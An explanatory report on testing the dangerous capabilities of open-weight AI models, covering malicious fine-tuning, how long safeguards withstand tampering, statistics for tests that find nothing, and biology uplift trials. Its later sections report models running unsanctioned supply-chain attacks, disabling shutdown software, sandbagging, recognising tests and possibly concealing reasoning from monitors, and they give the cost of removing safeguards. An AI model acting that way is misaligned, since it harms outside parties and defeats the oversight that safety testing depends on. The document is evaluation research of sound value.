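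OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to link several break-ins together. Every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but OpenAI states that no model solved any of the networks even with them. Professional hackers had not attempted the networks, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all five.

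Further training may have achieved so little because there were no refusals to remove and the browser was hardly any use. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising ideas and used its tools clumsily. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in working through long tasks, so a few hundred hacking exercises were unlikely to fix these problems. A later model that manages its time better might be much better at hacking without any special training, so malicious fine-tuning may not always add this little to hacking ability.

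OpenAI tried several other kinds of elicitation, including training on successful solutions and having the model choose among possible next steps. None raised the score by more than four points. But by extending a curve through its results, OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own machine can make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

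### How far to trust the study

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open-weight ones, and it gave the rivals no browser on its in-house biology tests. It used only jailbreaks to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues admit that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals. This does not seriously weaken OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, because the underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. But it makes the study a poor guide to the worst that anyone could have done with open-weight models in August 2025.

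The comparison with o3 is harder to defend. The fact that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 shows that it was below High only if OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High. The comparison also assumes that the same threshold suits a hosted model and one whose weights are published, which Tse and colleagues dispute. On some tests, the altered model's results were close enough to o3's that an error in either assumption could change the conclusion.

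OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous in only two domains. Its framework covers a third, the ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from the High threshold in that domain and that a little more training would not change this. They may well have been right, but they did not test it. Within the two domains, the training sets were small, the hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the agents used simple tools. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and did not try adding it back.

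Finally, OpenAI judged its own release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) saw an early draft and unpublished details of the method, and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. In response to one, OpenAI added the test on unpublished protocols, because the published ones might have been in a model's training data. The reviewers improved the study but had no power to stop the release.

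### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

OpenAI mainly asked how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. A developer that builds safeguards into the weights also wants to know what resources an attacker needs to undo them. Testers can graph the capability an attacker recovers against the resources used, measured in training steps, data, computing power or money. The vertical axis runs from the safeguarded model's score to the score of an otherwise identical model without the safeguard. The safeguard is durable if the line stays flat even when the attacker uses a lot of resources, but it offers little protection if the line rises steeply at the start.

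*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines the point where the attacker succeeds:

τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

θₜ is the model's weights after t training updates, L is the model's error on the attacker's chosen material, and ε is the error level that would satisfy the attacker. E is the average over random variation in the attack. If the attacker never reaches that error level, τ is infinite.

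This number applies only to one attack. Another attacker may use different data or take larger steps and succeed much sooner, and the developer needs to worry about the quickest attack. The definition also counts only training updates, so it leaves out any work of preparing the data. Besides fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues mention compressing the model, merging it with another model and editing its weights directly, and they warn that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

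### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous capability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for this and claimed it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers tried. Other researchers soon tested it, including Qi and colleagues in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method struggled against fine-tuning in these later tests, and that it also made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

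Similar claims have often failed when outsiders tested them. *TamperBench* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning can be enough to break a defence because it has many settings, such as the size and number of steps, and a defence tuned against one combination may fail against another. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* runs the same nine attacks on 21 models, some with added defences.

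The UK AI Security Institute was even more critical in 2025, judging that an attacker could undo the existing defences in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A developer about to publish weights should probably put very little trust in a claim that a defence is durable if only its inventors have tested it.

### Filtered training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to use dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without most documents on dangerous biology. They found these documents by searching for suspicious terms, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the results. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering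 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous biology. They first had to repair the benchmark, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology. In a stricter version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

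O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. The researchers also fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore disable a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

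A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a summary of the relevant biology paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that if an attacker can easily find the text, the attacker can also read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a simple fact, but it is less convincing for a difficult technical paper, where an untrained person may need the explanation more than the text.

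Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not the attitudes it can express. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, perhaps because writing it requires no specialized knowledge.

How thoroughly the developer filters probably matters too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has tested the model.

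### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps isn't a lot. An attacker who can manage a hundred steps already has the chips, software and skill to run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. They consider it enough to reverse the safeguard, while O'Brien and colleagues stress how well the models held out.

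At that price, each step costs half a cent, so an attacker would spend about $2.50 to remove a defence that lasts 500 steps from a model of this size, and $50 to remove one that lasts 10,000. The second defence looks twenty times as good on a graph of steps, but neither would stop someone who was planning to make a weapon.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and training documents cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. They add that nobody knows how the material's quality affects the attack.

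But when weights are published, only one person has to pay these costs. After that person has gathered the data and retrained the model, others can download the altered copy, as they already do with versions that have had their refusals removed. The developer should therefore compare the cost of removing a safeguard with the budget of the most capable attacker willing to share the result, rather than with an average attacker's budget.

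### Filtering biological models

Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and their preferred safeguard has been filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests this safeguard by fine-tuning a version of Evo 2 on sequences from such viruses. It compares the model's performance before and after fine-tuning at modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting how severe a disease a virus causes.

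Maiwald and colleagues cite another study, by Black and colleagues, in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viruses improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter. The durability graph therefore has no level that marks full recovery, so testers can see that the model has improved but not how much of the lost ability it has recovered.

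To avoid this problem, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the filtered versions' training data, and later fine-tuned the models on viral proteins. The table shows how much computing each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size at predicting missing pieces of viral proteins. An exaFLOP here means a billion billion calculations. The costs for the smaller models are calculated from the study's computing figures at its rate of $4 per H100-hour.

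| Model size | Computing for full recovery | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million parameters | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

The filter worked better on larger models. It removed more of their ability with viral proteins, and that ability was harder to restore. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they had more ability to regain. The filter hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

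These costs are for a broad group made up mostly of viruses that infect bacteria. Recovery was cheaper for some more worrying groups. At 650 million parameters, recovery on a set of dangerous human viruses took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. For influenza A, the fine-tuned model had caught up by the first measurement, after at most $2 of computing. A developer that reported only the cost for the most expensive group would overstate the protection for these more worrying groups.

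Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet links that skill to the risk of an actual weapon. They trained each model only once and tried only one kind of fine-tuning, so cheaper attacks may exist. They also left out the cost of finding the sequences. Most of the sequences are already public, which makes filtering training data less useful for protein models than it might be for a language model, if the documents removed are hard to replace.

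They suggest that the rising cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. As a rough projection, a model of 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 to restore if the cost rose in proportion to size. If it rose as steeply as it did between the models of 150 million and 650 million parameters, the cost would be between $100,000 and $200,000. A few protein models are weak evidence about a language model a hundred times as large, but even the higher figure is well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed an attacker would have.

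## What can be concluded when a test finds nothing

Suppose testers remove a model's refusals, train it further as an attacker might, and give it a dangerous task 300 times, and it fails every time. This is reassuring, but less so than you might expect from 300 runs, because ruling out a rare event takes far more runs than measuring an average.

A score of 80% on 300 benchmark questions has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300)), and a few chance errors barely change it. In a danger test, a single success by the model can change the conclusion, and testers who found none may have stopped before one occurred.

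### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

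p ≈ 3/n

If a model never succeeds at a dangerous task in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a success, the limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how dangerous the model seemed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. The true rate may be zero, so 1% is not the best estimate of it.

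At a success rate of 1%, a million attempts would produce 10,000 successes. To show that the expected number is no higher than one, testers would need about three million runs without a success. For long tasks, nobody could afford that many. One such task is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for hacking tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run on it by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The last column of the table uses that price per run.

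| Clean runs | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | $5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $500 million |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep that person's chance below 5%, the rate would have to be under about 1 in 5,800, and testers would need about 17,500 runs without a success to show that it was. Retrying helps most when the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked, as in most hacking, and helps less when each set of instructions has to be tested in a laboratory.

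The rule also gives a miss rate, which a developer needs when deciding whether to wait for a test. If a model counts as dangerous when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a 300-run test will miss a model at that threshold 74% of the time.

### Forecasting from the worst results

A pass-or-fail test can miss large differences in risk between prompts. One prompt might get a dangerous answer once in 100 tries and another once in a billion, but testers who try each once will probably see two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Testers can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, even if it never gives the answer.

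The method uses the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts. In practice, this means that every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time:

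| Number of prompts | Highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Nobody in this example has seen the model give a dangerous answer, but the developer has good reason to expect one after launch.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve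 to the scores of all the prompts. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

They also tested whether instructions that assign a model a job, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts in this test were off by five percentage points on average. That is a good result, but choosing a power-seeking answer is very different from actually seizing power.

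The forecasts have only been checked up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A developer that tries 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would be extrapolating a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to such numbers, but it would be too expensive to check. They also assume that real prompts resemble the test prompts. This assumption fails if an attacker studies the model's refusals and changes tactics, or if customers find a new use for the model.

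### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading a single answer can be. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The same change raised the figure from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1% to 27% for Phi-4.

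Generating 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity, sampled from that, and corrected for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. Testers who sample the copy 500 times will see the answer about 50 times. They count each occurrence as 0.001, the ratio of the original's rate to the copy's, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If they had sampled the original 500 times instead, they would probably have seen nothing, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.6%.

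Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain about one example of a 1-in-10,000 event, so the check is weak for the rarest answers. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be useless for another.

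In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for an unsafe copy by sampling from the original model and repeatedly moving the computing budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that one older method, which searches for prompts that trigger the behaviour, often finds none for the rarest targets and so gives an estimate of zero, which could easily leave a developer falsely reassured.

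So far these methods have mostly measured how often a model's refusals and other trained behaviour fail. This measurement is very useful for a hosted model with very many users. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. The measurement is much less useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, because refusals then offer little protection. Testers could apply the same methods to an altered copy to measure how often it gives correct instructions, but they would need an automatic way to judge whether the instructions work.

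### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three treats every run as a fresh trial. In practice, testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each several times, and a model that fails a scenario once will tend to fail it again. A standard correction is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 300 clean runs were 60 scenarios run five times each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 100 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 60 trials, and the limit is 5%. Testers normally estimate ρ from the pattern of successes and failures, but a clean result has no successes, so they have to guess it or borrow it from another model.

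AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) describes tests of how often a model would attack an outside software project and plant malicious code in it to help solve a simulated hacking exercise. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The testers switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports attack rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

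The main test had 90 scenarios, each run five times, or about 450 runs. If the same number applies to both models, the 95% intervals are roughly as follows:

| Model | Measured rate | If all 450 runs are independent | If repeat runs add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 25% to 34% | 21% to 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 4% to 9% | 3% to 13% |

The intervals don't overlap even in the last column, so the difference between the two models is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's zero is harder to interpret because AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. If those scenarios amounted to 50 independent runs, for example, the upper limit would be 6%, and GPT-5.5 might be almost as prone to such attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol.

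A large total number of runs can also include only a few for each model and task. In another exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. If it divided the runs evenly, each model had fewer than nine on each network. Even nine runs with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 28%.

### Tasks that do not resemble real attempts

Even when runs are perfectly independent, their results apply only to the kind of task the testers set. AISI had a language model write its hacking scenarios and told it what kinds of situation were likely to produce the behaviour, so 29.2% is not the rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary work. But AISI had also set aside the ten scenarios that produced the behaviour most often in early testing. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs of those scenarios, and including them would raise the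 overall rate to about 31%.

The rate in those ten scenarios changed much more, from 26 in 50 to 4 in 49, when Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. A tester who had included that sentence from the start and run each scenario once would have had about a 43% chance of finding nothing.

Test conditions can make a task easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no human security team watching the network, and Windows features that protect passwords were off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A model's failure under these conditions would reassure the developer more than a failure on a harder network, though a success does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended company.

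### Tests that try less hard than an attacker

If testers give a model poor tools or too little time, repeating the test only gives them a more precise estimate of how well the model does under those conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better tools and instructions without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could make several.

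Time limits have a similar effect. AISI reports that raising the cap on computing changes an agent's measured capability and how difficult a task it can solve. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, runs often ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so Souly and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), has the same problem with Claude Opus 4.8, which often ran out of room for text before finishing, whereas an attacker willing to wait would start another session.

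### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also misleading if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or it might deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that, during an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures exclude any tests the model recognized without mentioning it in writing.

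If a model recognised a random fifth of the tests and hid its abilities only in those, 240 of 300 clean runs would still count, and the upper limit would rise only from 1% to 1.25%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The most dangerous tasks often look the most artificial, because testers cannot use real victims or pathogens. If a model recognised every test in which it would otherwise have done something dangerous, clean runs would not be evidence of safety, however many there were.

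In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software that was about to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when it was told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to realise it was being tested, so it might act differently in normal use. The 2% is therefore not a safe estimate of how often the model would disobey a real user's instruction to allow shutdown.

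A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by writing that its target was only simulated. Souly and colleagues think this belief may have caused some of the attacks, and perhaps part of the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol. They do not simply accept the model's explanation, because it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. In one case it decided that a code was fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the code had 64.

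More realistic tests help, but it is hard to hide every clue that the model is being tested. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in one of its isolated test environments, the agent worked out AISI's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite measures meant to prevent this. Testers can also fine-tune a model on a dangerous task to make sandbagging difficult. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people have good examples to train on. Fine-tuning can't draw out a skill that no human has, such as finding a type of software flaw that nobody knows about.

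### Lower bounds and safety arguments

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A success proves that the model has at least that much capability, but a failure may be due to the tools, the prompt or the tester rather than the model. They regard this as a basic limit of judging models by their behaviour, which better tests of the same kind cannot remove.

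AISI also stressed that its Zero Energy results were a minimum, and that the models could probably do more than it had shown. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through the network, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, its true success rate there is probably at least 78%. Help Net Security adds that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results.

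Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test that finds nothing could in principle be good evidence about the risk of misuse, because testers only have to find what a human attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. This holds if the testers are more skilled than the attackers and have access that attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without refusals. The testers' advantage mostly disappears when the developer publishes the weights, because attackers then have the same access and much more time. It is weaker still when the risk comes from a model acting on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at finding them.

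The usual reply is that nobody should rely on a clean result alone. A developer can include it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and use other evidence to support the premises that the result doesn't establish. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Barnett and Thiergart would accept part of this reply, since they argued in an earlier paper that developers should state and justify their assumptions, but they doubt whether developers can justify them.

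I think some of these assumptions can be tested.

 

Treating a negative result as evidence of safety assumes, among other things, that the test would have caught a dangerous model. Zero Energy offers some evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models solved the network every time they finished a run. The test can therefore detect that level of skill, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure informative. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its "Elite" hacking challenges. Without a model that does solve them, it is hard to know whether the two models lack the skill or the set-up stops any model from showing it. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Such a game can give a miss rate if the organisers know which models are sandbagging.

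Companies often report that they found no evidence of a problem without showing that their tests would have detected one. OpenAI said it had not seen GPT-6 Astra conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the model's ability to evade monitoring may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That inference is only as reliable as OpenAI's ability to detect concealed reasoning, which is inherently difficult.

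Testers can also build a safety case from fewer runs by breaking an attack into steps. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and the model fails all 300 separate trials of each one. Its success rate on each step is then at most about 1%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all three is at most about 0.01³, or one in a million. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole attack would take about three million runs instead of 900.

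This calculation works only if the model has to do every step itself. A person with some training might do two of the steps unaided and need the model only for the third, which brings the limit back to 1%. The steps also may not be independent, since better tools or further training could improve all three at once. If the model will be available only on the developer's servers, monitoring might make up for these weaknesses. A developer publishing the weights would need evidence that no attacker could do the missing steps or find a way around them, which more runs of the same test cannot provide.

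## From a test score to harm in the world

A model that fails an easy test of knowledge is probably safe, since one that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is very unlikely to be able to talk a beginner through making one. If a model passes, nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. It may still be unable to guide a beginner, just as plenty of people with good marks in virology have never grown a virus. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, describes this "weird one-directionality" in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*.

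Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, and gives it a quiz that 99% of dangerous models would pass. The quiz is fairly easy, so 60% of safe models would pass too. Failing would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.1%, but passing would raise it only to 8%. As models improve and nearly all of them pass, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

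A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would to make it succeed, and if an attacker would need what the test covers. A trained microbiologist already knows the basics but might want help with one difficult step, and a model that did badly overall could still provide it.

Righetti worried that when models passed a test, companies would write a harder one, models would pass that too, and decision-makers might still find the evidence too flimsy to justify keeping weights private or pausing development. He thought this could happen as soon as 2025 or 2026. In a post for METR (2026), he reports that models now outperform experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies had used to help rule out danger.

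### Multiplying the steps

A developer can turn a test score into a risk estimate by breaking an attack into steps, estimating the chance of success at each step with and without the model, and multiplying the chances in each case. The table shows this calculation for an invented biological attack by someone with little training.

| Step | No model | Model helps with planning | Model also helps in the laboratory |
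|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Obtain the materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Produce the pathogen | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Release it effectively | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four steps | 0.06% | 0.18% | 1.8% |

The model that helps only with planning would look alarming on a written test, but it raises the attacker's overall chance of success only from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 560. The chance stays low because someone who fails in the laboratory 98% of the time will nearly always fail overall. Adding help in the laboratory raises the chance another tenfold, to about 1 in 56.

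Whether the first increase counts as small depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do. Tripling the chance of success at any one step triples the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If 1,000 people tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, which is not small if each one could start a pandemic. Once planning succeeds 90% of the time, though, even a perfect planner could raise the overall chance by only a ninth. Further gains on written questions then matter very little, and the developer should spend its testing budget on the laboratory step.

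In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera uses the same arithmetic to argue that the danger is limited. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%, so an unskilled attacker who gets help with a few steps is still very unlikely to succeed.

This is correct if the attacker gets one try at each step and the steps are independent. With three tries at each step, 50% becomes 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven is 39%. The steps also tend not to be independent, because people who are good at one are often good at the others. Suppose one attacker in ten has training and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed about 46% of the time. The average is still 50% per step, but the overall chance is about 5%, and the trained tenth accounts for over 90% of the successes, so tests on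 beginners would miss most of the danger.

### What each kind of test costs and leaves out

Testers can estimate the numbers in such a table with increasingly realistic tests. The costs of the biology tests below come from Righetti, and the price per hacking run is Help Net Security's figure for AISI's Zero Energy network.

| Test | Example and cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | LAB-Bench, a large set of biology questions and short exercises: $2.9 million | Adapting a plan to a particular laboratory |
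| Troubleshooting | Virology Capabilities Test: about $0.4 million | Whether a beginner would notice the problem, describe it properly and be able to act on the answer |
| Simulated operation | A run on Zero Energy: $168, plus the experts' time to build the network | Active defenders, and anything that happens before or after the simulated part |
| Controlled trial with people | Active Site's laboratory trial: $1.9 million, and over a year's work for a team of four | Steps too dangerous or impractical to include, and models released after the trial |

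The trial does not cost much more than the benchmarks. A developer can cheaply rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti points out that this is less of an advantage if models beat the experts within months and someone has to build a harder benchmark.

Results for the same skill can differ a lot between kinds of test. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and recent models scored 55% to 61%. Beginners who could use models scored 28%, which is higher than the experts' average but only about half of what the models scored alone. A model's own score therefore overstates what a beginner can get out of it.

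Models still helped beginners a great deal with work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared beginners who had models with beginners who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

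*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

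The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The usual formula for the difference, in percentage points, gives

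−1.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) × 100 = −1.38 ± 7.46

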